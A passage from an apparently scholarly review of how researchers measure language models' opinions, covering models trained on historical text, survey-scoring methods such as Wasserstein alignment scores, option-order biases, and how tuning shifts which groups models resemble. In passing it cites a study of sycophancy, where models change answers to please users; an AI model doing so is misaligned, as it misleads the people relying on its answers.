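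Evidence about the social attitudes of these models consists mostly of examples. Levine and colleagues state that Talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend users, but they don't measure this. Kocur likewise warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitism, and illustrates this with sample output. A sample shows that a model can produce such a statement, but testing whether it expresses a view by default requires asking neutral questions many times, counting the answers, and comparing them with those of a model trained on other text.

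*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a count. It compared Talkie's moral judgements with old opinion polls and found that they agreed in direction on five of eight items. Random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that Talkie has the morals of its period. It is also weak evidence against the idea, because the polls cover people who never published anything, and even the oldest polls come after Talkie's cutoff. Regular national polling with representative samples began only in the mid-1930s.

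(The main experiment in that paper measured people instead. Its 240 participants tried to predict how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge a series of morally charged situations. Afterwards, those who had dealt with Talkie were less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. Yakura and colleagues stress that talking to such a model cannot establish what people in the past believed.)

Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern web pages with the same architecture and amount of computation as Talkie. They compared the two on language, arithmetic and general knowledge. A much better test, which is now feasible, would be to ask both base models the same survey questions. This would show directly how far changing the text changes opinions.

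*Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the past, partly addresses this question. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) based its 866 questions on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, many by authors with a distinct point of view. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist would have seen it in 1922. The original writer credits Indians themselves, while one wrong answer comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

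For models whose probabilities are accessible, the test checks whether the real answer gets a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions that call for a passage from a particular social context, the Talkie base model ranked the real answer first 24.9% of the time, and its web-trained twin did so 13.6% of the time. The training text is the main difference between the two models, so it must account for most of the gap. But wrong answers can differ from real ones in style as well as in opinion, and a web-trained model may give a real answer a low probability just because it sounds old-fashioned. The gap therefore shows that training on old text makes a model better at recognising how people of the time wrote, but an unknown part of the gap is due to what those people thought.

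### Modern models asked to speak for the past

It is much cheaper to ask a modern model to answer as if it were 1910, but the answers may be anachronistic. A modern corpus contains some text from 1910, but also a century of later writing about the period, including histories, costume dramas and jokes about Victorians.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested the idea in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A program they had trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. A far smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 produced text whose estimated dates closely matched those of real passages, although the text was less coherent.

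After further training on about 200 question-and-answer pairs drawn from books of the period, GPT-4o-mini gave answers that expert readers considered plausible for 1914 in 80% of cases, compared with 48% before and 64% for the larger GPT-4o. When other experts had to pick the one real passage out of four, they chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the retrained model's answer 30% of the time. The experts who rated plausibility found attitudes very hard to judge. Underwood and colleagues give the example "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

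Part of this result no longer holds for newer models. *Chronologic* also has models write their own answers, which other models compare with real answers and deliberately flawed ones. On the tasks that call for a passage or a line of dialogue from a given context, GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, on a scale where genuine answers average about 90. The tuned version of Talkie scored 32.9. GPT-4o's prose was about 79 years too modern on average, and GPT-6 Astra's only four. The newer models also respond to the social context they are given, since GPT-5.4's score on these tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers swapped the descriptions of who was supposed to be answering.

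The errors that remain in recent models tend to exaggerate whatever separates the past from present-day norms. In nineteenth-century dialogue, their characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people would not have, and women are implausibly pious. A modern model that answers a survey as someone from 1910 may therefore give more traditional answers than people in 1910 would have, even if its answers sound right.

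To score well on written answers, a model also needs to give only one plausible reply per question. Estimating how many people once disapproved of divorce is a different task, because a model could write a convincing letter from each side even if its estimate of their relative sizes was wrong. The output probabilities of a model trained on old text are a more natural source for such proportions, but they would still describe the people who published.

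## How surveys are used to measure a model's opinions

To compare a language model with the public, researchers must first turn its output into something like a poll result. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel to nine models and compared the answers with those of American adults overall and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

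### From a survey question to an opinion distribution

For people, the opinion distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, usually weighted so that groups count in proportion to their size in the population. For a model, the researchers write a prompt with the question, the options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer", so the next token should be a letter. They record the model's probability for each letter, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the letter probabilities to add up to 100%.

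Suppose a question about fear of crime has four options, labelled A to D, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a fifth, E, for declining to answer. A model assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 to A through D, 0.10 to E, and the remaining 0.30 to other tokens. Dividing the first four by their total of 0.60 gives an opinion distribution of 50%, 33%, 8% and 8%. The refusal rate is 0.10 divided by 0.70, the total for all five options, or 14%. Santurkar and colleagues compare this rate with human refusals separately.

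Comparing only the most common answers can hide large differences. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the World Values Survey. In 1996, 70.1% of Bangladeshis called army rule a very bad way to govern the country. In 2018 only 38.9% did, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the cases where a country's answers had shifted.

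### Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated percentages

Reading token probabilities takes little computation, since one pass through the model gives the whole distribution. However, it requires access to those probabilities, and some developers reveal few or none.

Repeated sampling needs only the text of the answers. Researchers ask the same question many times and count the replies, as Xu and colleagues did with the Supreme Court cases. The counts are noisy, so if a model picks an option half the time, an estimate from 30 replies will have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The number of queries also grows quickly. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used 33,600 queries to test GPT-4o-mini on 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group, twenty times each. Sampling also requires some randomness in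 how the software picks tokens, because at a temperature setting of zero it always picks the most probable one and repetition adds almost nothing.

The third method is to ask the model to write down a percentage for each answer option, such as 25% for A and 20% for B. This method needs only one reply and works with any model that can follow the instruction.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the three approaches in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. For the second, they told the model to write a row of 30 letters, as if 30 members of a group had answered, instead of asking it repeatedly. They named the group, such as Republicans or the people of a particular country, and used total variation to measure how far the result was from that group's real answers. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions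 to match, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | Row of 30 letters | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Giving every option the same share would score 0.363. Token probabilities did worse than this baseline, which uses no information about the group, and stated percentages did clearly better. Part of the gap between the first two columns is sampling noise, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

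Token probabilities did badly because they were concentrated on one or two options. In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were far from those in the prompt, although it could state the correct probabilities and produce a series of flips in about the right proportions. This fits what preference optimisation can do to a 70–30 split. Mathematically flattening the token probabilities cut GPT-4's error to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469.

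Meister and colleagues conclude that token probabilities understate how well models can represent a group. That is right if the aim is to measure what a model can report about Republicans, for example. But token probabilities are the right measure of what the model will tell users who ask about gun laws. If it gives the same answer 99 times out of 100, the lopsided distribution is correct, and a more even spread of stated percentages would hide that.

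### The alignment score

Total variation does not depend on the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". Both models have a total variation of 1 from the public, the maximum, although the first model's answer is much closer to the public's.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers have to move. They number the options 1 to N in order, and moving all the answers by one option costs 1, so moving 10% of them by two options costs 0.2. The distance W is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other. The alignment score for a question is then

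1 − W / (N − 1)

where N − 1 is the largest possible distance, from one end of the scale to the other. The score for a whole survey is the average over its questions. In the example above, with four options, the model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.667 and the other scores 0. (If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", it gets the average of the other numbers.)

For ordered options, W is easy to calculate by hand. At each step along the scale, take the share of answers given so far in each distribution, find the difference, and add up the differences. Here are two models compared with the public on a question with four options:

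| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | W | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | | |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.833 |

After each of the first three options, the running totals are 10, 30 and 60 for the humans and 0, 10 and 40 for model A. The totals differ by 10, 20 and 20 points, which add up to 50, so W is 0.5. Model B's running totals are 25, 50 and 75. They differ from the human totals by 15, 20 and 15 points, which also add up to 50. Both models therefore score 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.833.

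Model A leans the same way as the public, but more strongly. Model B would give 25% to each option on any question, so a model whose output doesn't depend on the question can score as well as one that favors particular answers. Total variation would not distinguish the two models either, because it is 0.20 for both.

These scores also look better than they are. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options always scores at least 0.5, however many options there are. Even if every human picks the option at one end, the model's answers are on average only half the length of the scale away. A score of 0.8 may therefore be no better than a model would get by guessing.

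*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) shows how close to guessing language models can be. The researchers told base models which American group to answer for, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and that group's answers on a set of Pew questions. Guessing, with answers spread evenly across the options, gave a distance of 0.178. Llama-2-7B's distances ranged from 0.173 to 0.195 depending on the prompt, and most prompts did worse than guessing. The much larger Llama-3-70B reached 0.138 with its best prompt, but 0.209 when told to answer as if it belonged to the group. To estimate how low the distance could realistically go, the researchers also compared the human respondents with random resamples of themselves, which gave 0.031. An alignment score is much easier to interpret alongside the distances for guessing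 and for resampled humans.

### Default answers and population estimates

A researcher can ask a model whether divorce is ever justifiable, or ask it what percentage of Egyptians think so. The first question gets a default answer, which is evidence of what the model tends to say, while the second gets a population estimate, which is evidence of the information it has about other people's views. A model could correctly estimate that most people in a country think divorce is never justifiable, and still answer that it is justifiable when the question doesn't mention a country.

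People can estimate a group's opinions without sharing them. Meister and colleagues also had paid volunteers guess how various groups of Americans had answered questions about politics and books. A volunteer's guess about Republicans, for example, was not a report of the volunteer's own opinion. The volunteers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages.

Default answers test more directly than population estimates whether a model has adopted opinions from its corpus. A population estimate could be accurate just because the corpus contains newspaper reports of the relevant poll, even if hardly any of the corpus's writers share the majority's view. The difference between default answers and population estimates is less clear for base models, since everything they produce is a prediction of what some writer would put next.

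Many studies fall between the two. Santurkar and colleagues collected default answers, but in a second test they steered the models towards a group, for example by telling them to pretend to be a Democrat. Because the prompt names a group, the answer is closer to a population estimate, but role-play can lead to caricature. When Meister and colleagues had models answer as Democrats about how likely they were to read a given book, 25% of the simulated answers were "very likely", compared with 12% of real Democrats' answers.

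Stated percentages are ambiguous if the prompt names no population. Percentages normally describe a group of people, so the model may well be estimating the views of some unspecified public rather than reporting its own. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used this method with questions from the World Values Survey and treated the percentages as the model's own opinion distribution. Their prompts also included five example questions with distributions filled in, which makes it more likely that the model was estimating a public's views. Saha and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what share of people in a named country, such as France in 2010, would choose each option. Their results are clearly population estimates, even when the prompt leaves out the year, because it still names the country.

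### Order and label effects

The most damaging objection to early survey results is that the models were responding to the layout of the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The distribution of Americans' answers is known and varies widely between questions. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, for instance, but few of those asked had given birth in the previous year. A base model that had learned these facts should give even answers to the first question and lopsided answers to the second, but each model's answers were about equally spread out on both.

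All the models were substantially biased towards or against the letter A, and the smaller ones were especially biased towards it. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by putting the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaging the results. After that, the base models' answers to every question were split almost exactly evenly among the options, whatever the model's size or training text. The tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

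A model can therefore seem to resemble one group more than another just because the first group's answers are more evenly spread. A model that always answers like model B will score 1 with a group that splits evenly and 0.833 with the group in the worked example, regardless of what either group believes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew questions and the World Values Survey, where the models scored highest with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. These included the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found base models to resemble most.

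A base model that answers evenly may still have learned opinions from its corpus. It may be bad at answering lettered questions, a skill that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think only appears in larger models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models give far more invalid survey answers than tuned ones, often listing several options instead of picking one. The OLMo 3 base model's close match with its pretraining text would be hard to explain if its answers were pure noise. Its answers could be nearly even and still match the text if they leaned slightly but consistently away from 50–50.

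People are also influenced by the order of options, so pollsters have long shuffled them. But Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues found in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) that models do not generally have the same biases as people. Shuffling is now common in tests of models too. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews the research on this problem, calls it the only workable remedy when a model returns nothing but text. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automatically reverse the options, change their labels or remove "don't know".

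Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with reordered options and reported that the results held. Liu and colleagues ran the same check on the percentages that models stated. For each model, they compared its alignment scores for different countries before and after shuffling the options. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.966 to 0.997, with GPT-5 highest. Option order is therefore unlikely to explain which countries a model appears to resemble. The check does not address the other half of the objection, because a model that always gave every option an equal percentage would also pass it.

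The order of answer options now has little effect on many recent models, but not all. The clearest evidence comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models change their answers to please users. Across the models it tested, an answer gained only 2.1 percentage points from being listed first, and changing which letter labeled each answer had no effect. The exception was gpt-5-mini, where order shifted answers by up to 23.3 points. In the initial test, 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts, including those with the order reversed. These models hardly vary their answers, which partly explains why order matters less and also leaves repeated sampling with little to measure.

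Small models remain vulnerable to these biases. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answer of models based on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the 0.167 by which either model in the worked example fell short of a perfect score. Some biases also persist in larger models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current tuned models, including reasoning models, can still lean very heavily towards "yes" or "no". Wrong answers are easy to spot in its logic questions, but the same lean would be harder to notice in a survey of opinions.

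### Forced choice and free text

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' answers to such questions match what they write when free to use their own words. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four answer options for each, none of them neutral. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models this test, 10 of which used prompts that pushed the model to pick an answer.

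Without that push, many of the ten models they tested would not pick one. The most compliant gave a valid answer to 75.8% of the statements, and four gave none. In a sample of the invalid replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. Adding more pressure, such as a claim that the user would otherwise be fired, made some models more compliant and others less. If a model would otherwise have discussed both sides, a forced answer is not really its default answer.

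Röttger and colleagues then looked more closely at GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which had given the most valid answers. Small changes of wording reversed some of those answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did so on 14. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's map. Still, with every wording, both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the map.

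Finally, they asked both models to write short texts, such as a blog post, that took a clear position on each statement. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing, and matched human judges at least 99% of the time. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing in multiple-choice form to agreeing in free text on any statement.

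That one-sidedness suggests a bias in at least one of the formats. The models may tend to tick "agree" on a questionnaire, or to argue against whatever statement they are asked to write about. Either tendency could produce this result without any change in political opinion, and the results don't distinguish between them. The prompts for the written texts also demanded a clear stance, so the models were still forced to choose. But writing a text is closer to how people use a chatbot than filling in a questionnaire is.

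One defence of questionnaires is that their results agree with one another. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass Test by citing David Rozado, who found that models lean the same way on a range of tests. This agreement supports claims about a model's general leaning, as does the fact that GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in one quarter of the map. But agreement between tests does little to answer the objection about free text if the other tests also offer a fixed set of answers.

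*Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects both multiple-choice answers, which are easy to compare, and free text, which is closer to normal use and does not invite automatic agreement. To compare free text with a survey, researchers have to convert it into the survey's options. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) does this in a second step, using a model to check whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one option. The results can then be compared with the public's answers, but not quite like for like, because the people in the survey ticked boxes.

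How much of this applies to current models is uncertain. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are now several generations old, and Röttger and colleagues thought more thorough tuning might make later models more stable. Some evidence supports this. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Moore and colleagues found in 2024 that models were somewhat more consistent across different wordings of questions about values than other work had suggested. They were still inconsistent on controversial topics, which are often the ones on which public opinion has changed the most.

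## Which social groups base and tuned models resemble

Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that OpenAI's early base models came closest to the poll answers of Americans with moderate politics and low incomes, while its tuned model text-davinci-003 came closest to those of liberals, postgraduates and people with family incomes of $100,000 or more. Many later studies of models' opinions build on this result or dispute it.

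### The shift from moderates to liberals

The study tested four base models and five tuned models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion weights. Each model answered the 1,498 Pew questions by default, with no social group mentioned in the prompt. The table gives the alignment scores of ada, a small OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, the newest tuned model in the study.

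| Political views of respondents | ada (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |

Ada resembled conservatives slightly more than liberals, while text-davinci-003 clearly resembled liberals more. There is a similar reversal by education. Ada's score falls from 0.835 for people who did not finish high school to 0.800 for postgraduates, while text-davinci-003's rises from 0.684 to 0.716. The reversal is smaller for income. Ada's score falls from 0.833 for the lowest income group to 0.807 for the highest, while text-davinci-003's rises from 0.692 to 0.708.

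However, text-davinci-003 is not a tuned version of ada. It has about 500 times as many weights and descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so some of the difference could come from the corpus. The closest the study has to a matched pair is AI21's j1-grande and the model AI21 made by tuning it. J1-grande scored 0.014 lower with liberals than with conservatives, and its tuned version scored 0.008 higher. That is a shift in the same direction, but less than half the difference between ada and text-davinci-003. (AI21 published so little about j1-grande that it may have had some tuning too.)

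OpenAI's largest models resemble liberals more than conservatives, and the gap grows with each version. It is 0.001 in the base model davinci, then 0.008, 0.019 and 0.038 in text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. The gap in text-ada-001, a small tuned model, is almost the same as in ada. Tuning therefore does not always make a model noticeably more liberal, and the size of the shift probably depends on the developer's training data.

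Santurkar and colleagues also name groups that all the models matched poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The detailed scores only partly support this. Ada matched people aged 65 and over worse than any other age group, and widowed people worse than any other marital group. But davinci matched Mormons (0.769) better than atheists (0.759), and ada matched people who attend services more than once a week (0.816) about as well as people who never do (0.815). For text-davinci-003, Mormons scored about the same as Protestants, and very conservative people scored far lower than both.

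The group a model most resembles also changes with the subject. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives. Across traits such as income, religion and ideology, the group that text-davinci-003 matched best overall was its best match on only 57.5% of topics.

### Evenly spread answers and one-sided answers

A model that always picks the public's most popular answer can score lower than one that spreads its answers evenly whatever the question. In the earlier example, where the public splits 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across four options, evenly spread answers scored 0.833, while always picking the most popular option scores only 0.667. Text-davinci-003 concentrates its answers almost this much, typically giving one option a probability above 0.99. Its answers express approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, and Santurkar and colleagues describe such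 answers as almost a caricature of liberal opinion. Its lower scores therefore do not show that its most likely answers are less popular with Americans than ada's.

The same problem can affect which groups a model seems to resemble. Suppose 80% of postgraduates and 60% of people without a high-school diploma agree with a statement. A model that splits its answers evenly scores 0.7 with the postgraduates and 0.9 with the less educated group. A model that always agrees scores 0.8 with the postgraduates and 0.6 with the less educated group. The ranking reverses even though most people in both groups agree with the statement. Tuning that only made a model's answers more one-sided could therefore make the model seem more like educated people.

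Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that the evenness of a group's answers matters for the Pew results. Within their categories, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics have the most evenly spread answers, and people over 65 and widowed people have the least even. A base model that answered at random would thus appear to favour and neglect many of the same groups as ada. They suggest that tuned models' shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be an artefact, caused by biases towards particular answer positions and letters. Llama 2 70B Chat was an exception to the link between evenness and alignment until they corrected for option order, after which it followed the same trend as the other models.

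Party allows a cleaner comparison than schooling. The base models' scores for Republicans and Democrats never differ by more than 0.012, which suggests that the two parties' answers are about equally even. Santurkar and colleagues also repeated their survey with each question's options in a random order:

| Alignment score with | ada, original order | ada, random order | text-davinci-003, original order | text-davinci-003, random order |
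|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| Democrats | 0.804 | 0.791 | 0.718 | 0.703 |

When the answer options were put in random order, text-davinci-003's gap between the parties widened from 0.039 to 0.047. If its partisan lean had come only from favouring the first option or the letter A, the random order should have removed most of it. Evenly spread answers probably explain most of the base models' pattern, but they cannot explain why text-davinci-003 is closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Its resemblance to educated and wealthy people is less certain, because those groups' answers are also less evenly spread than other groups' answers.

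### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

If a model's default answers favour some groups, a user might try to correct this by naming another group in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups and 500 of the more contentious questions. They gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, put it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted only the version that worked best, so their results are better than a user could expect.

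Most models moved closer to the group they were imitating, but by a similar amount for every group, so some disparity between groups remained in every model. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 when it answered as a liberal and 0.748 as a conservative.

Suh and colleagues used the same kinds of prompt with four newer base models, and some did worse than guessing. The models did much better after training on 3,229 other Pew questions and each group's actual answers. Llama-3-70B's average distance from the groups fell from 0.138 with its best prompt to 0.094, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 0.173 to 0.106.

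The improvement carried over to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey from another institution, where Llama-3-70B's distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. The distance was 0.208 for guessing and 0.033 for resampled humans. This suggests that a model's failure to imitate a group is poor evidence of what it has learned about that group. Some of the gain may come from knowledge the base model already had but an ordinary prompt did not bring out, although the survey training also supplied new information.

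More recently, Gong, Sanders and Schneier tested a tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They used 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. In one test, GPT-4o-mini answered each question twenty times as a member of a group, explaining its choice. In the other, it stated a percentage for each option.

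The percentages were closer to the group's real answers in 77.3% of cases. All twenty simulated individuals often chose the same option, whereas the stated percentages were spread about as widely as people's answers, or slightly more widely.

GPT-4o-mini was least accurate about conservatives. The average error in a group's mean answer was 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. After adjustment for the question and other characteristics, the error was 0.065 higher for very conservative people than for moderates, but only 0.013 higher for very liberal people. The difference was smaller for error in the whole distribution of answers, which did not vary significantly by race or gender.

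This is consistent with a corpus that contains less conservative text than liberal text, but the percentages are population estimates, so they do not show that GPT-4o-mini gives liberal answers by default. The study also covers only one small model from 2024, whose training data may have included summaries of the survey. Newer models may predict conservatives better, but that would not show whether their own default answers have changed.

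### Younger and older respondents

The available evidence weakly suggests that models do not resemble older respondents most, which counts against the idea that pretraining simply passes on an older generation's outlook.

On the Pew questions, ada's alignment score falls with age, from 0.828 for people aged 18 to 29 to 0.800 for people over 65. But the oldest group's answers are also the least evenly spread across the options, so a model that guessed at random would show a similar decline. Text-davinci-003 scores nearly the same with the youngest group (0.700) and the oldest (0.698). A model that gives one-sided answers can score higher with groups whose members mostly agree, so this near-tie might hide a lean towards the young.

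*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared models' values with those of different age groups, using World Values Survey questions in 13 categories and varied prompts to make the results more reliable. Models generally leaned towards the values of younger people, especially in comparisons with the American population, though the lean varied by category. Telling a model which age group it belonged to did not readily close the gaps. This is the most direct evidence on age, but it predates most of the models in use today. Also, if older people's answers to these questions are more one-sided, a model that spreads its answers evenly could appear closer to younger people without sharing their values.

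A lean towards the young could have several causes. People who post a lot online may be younger than the public. The contractors who tuned OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, were also mostly young, and almost none were over 65. The lean may instead be political. Younger Americans are more liberal on many issues, so any liberal model will look young. Comparing a model with young conservatives and old liberals would help to separate age from politics.

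These results also have some bearing on whether models' opinions trail the public's. If people mostly keep the opinions they formed early in life, the public opinion of 1995 survives best among today's older respondents, since everyone who was an adult then is now at least 49. A model whose opinions were thirty years out of date should then resemble older people on questions where the generations disagree. A lean towards the young therefore counts against a long lag, unless the people who wrote the training text were well ahead of the public of their day. It is weak evidence about a lag of a few years, because an age group such as 30 to 49 spans two decades.

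### Which stage of tuning changes opinions

Santurkar and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not tell which part of post-training caused the shift. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions as the models were trained to imitate example answers and then during preference optimisation. They started from four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and saved copies at regular intervals during training.

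Each copy wrote five free-text answers to each of 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration. The questions covered 11 topics and came from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral about the topic. In a check of 100 answers, its classifications agreed with human judgement 92% of the time. Free-text answers avoid lettered options, which base models handle badly.

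Training on example answers changed the models' opinions a great deal, and early. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. That share was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of software-generated examples, raised neutral answers by only 1 point but support for immigration by 15.

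The models moved in the direction of their training examples. Bhatia and colleagues sampled examples related to the survey topics and classified 72.3% of those from WildChat as neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca as supportive. Neither dataset was mainly meant to teach political opinions. "Supportive" means in favour of whatever the topic is, so Alpaca may mostly teach models to be agreeable, which can still look like an opinion when someone asks about immigration.

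Preference optimisation usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues compared three common methods: PPO, which uses a reward model, and DPO and SimPO, which do not. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, but some were sizeable with UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset:

| Change in support, in percentage points | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
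| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ more in length, tone or style. For example, a judge who prefers the clearer of two pro-immigration answers teaches the model to write clearly, whatever the judge thinks about immigration.

To test this explanation, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side consistently. With DPO, the smaller Llama model became much more supportive of immigration when trained to prefer the supportive answers. When trained to prefer the opposing answers, it shifted only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. PPO had almost no effect in either direction, because it penalises a model for moving away from its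 starting point. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

DPO can therefore strengthen an opinion more easily than it can reverse one. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest commercial models, because developers use their own data and do not fully disclose how they combine methods. Bhatia and colleagues point to a 2026 report in which Engels and others found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, which suggests that example answers matter in larger models too.

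The experiment shows that base models pretrained on the same corpus can give different default answers after fairly brief training. Because it leaves out pretraining, it does not show how much of a tuned model's opinion was already in the base model.

### The opinions that reward models favour

Reward models stand in for human judges, so their opinions could pass to every model trained with them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven open reward models using 493 of the Pew questions. Elle had each model score every answer option and converted the scores into an opinion distribution, giving higher-scoring options larger shares. Elle then compared this distribution with each demographic group's.

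The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They were also a relatively good match for people with incomes below $30,000 and people who supported neither main party, and a relatively poor match for some religious groups and people at the political extremes. The ranking of groups was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Elle found no evidence that naming a group in the prompt could remove these biases.

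These are largely the groups that ada matched best. Among regions, levels of schooling, parties and incomes, its highest scores were for Southerners, people who had not finished high school, supporters of neither main party and people earning less than $30,000. Evenly spread answers are therefore a likely explanation here too, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that human judges move models' answers toward those of liberal and educated people.

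The method can easily produce nearly even splits. If four options receive rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, their shares run only from 23% to 28%. This reward model would appear to resemble whichever group was most divided, even though it consistently scored the fourth option highest. Elle points out that preference learning depends on which answer gets the higher reward rather than on the absolute scores. A more informative test would therefore compare the answers that reward models rank first with each group's favourite answers.

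### Contractors, developers and earlier models as teachers

In some respects, OpenAI's tuned models resemble the people who helped tune them. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's contractors were mostly young, college-educated, and Southeast Asian or white. Santurkar and colleagues note that this broadly fits the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best. They do not claim that the contractors caused the resemblance, because OpenAI has not published who tuned its commercial products or with what data. Contractors also follow written guidelines, so a liberal answer may reflect the developer's instructions more than the opinion of the contractor who wrote or chose it.

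Even so, it makes sense to think of these people as a second set of teachers. They are so few that they resemble the single teacher or celebrity who can change opinion quickly. But many of them are the same age as the model's users, so their influence is closer to horizontal than to oblique transmission.

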